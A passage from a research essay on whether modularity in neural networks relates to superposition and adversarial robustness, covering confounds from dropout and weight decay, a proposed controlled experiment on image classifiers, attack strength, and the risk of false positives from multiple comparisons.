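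Training methods could also create a misleading correlation in either direction. Bereska and colleagues found that dropout reduced superposition, and Lange and colleagues found that it raised Q. Pooling networks trained with and without dropout might therefore make modularity appear to reduce superposition. But Lange's group found that an L2 penalty also raised Q. In Stevinson and colleagues' transformers, stronger weight decay, a similar penalty, squeezed activity into fewer dimensions and made attacks follow the overlap between classes more closely. Pooling networks trained with different penalties might therefore make modularity appear to increase superposition.

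### The missing test

No published study seems to have tested whether Q, n-cut or C correlates with adversarial accuracy. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 would again require at least about 85 networks, all with the same architecture, training recipe and density, and with nearly equal accuracy on clean images.

An experimenter could use hidden layers of 64 units in four groups and give every unit 16 incoming and 16 outgoing connections between hidden layers. All of these connections would stay within the unit's group in the most modular networks, while only about four in each direction would do so in the least modular. Density and the number of connections per unit would be the same in every network, so neither could explain a difference in robustness.

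The attack should be at least as thorough as the one Stevinson and colleagues used, and it should adapt to the network, for example by also targeting the most influential module. The experimenter should also run an attack that does not use gradients, because a network can seem robust only because its gradients are uninformative.

A robustness advantage can also disappear when the attack is larger. Shah and Raj (2023), in *Fixed Inter-Neuron Covariability Induces Adversarial Robustness*, compared an ordinary network with one whose units had to keep a fixed pattern of joint activity. On Fashion-MNIST, a strong set of attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.05 reduced accuracy to 39 per cent in the ordinary network and 47 per cent in the constrained one. When the limit was 0.2, both accuracies were close to zero.

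The experimenter should choose the modularity score, the number of groups and the attack size before seeing any results. Someone who tries 20 independent combinations has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one correlation that is significant at the 5 per cent level, even if modularity has no effect.
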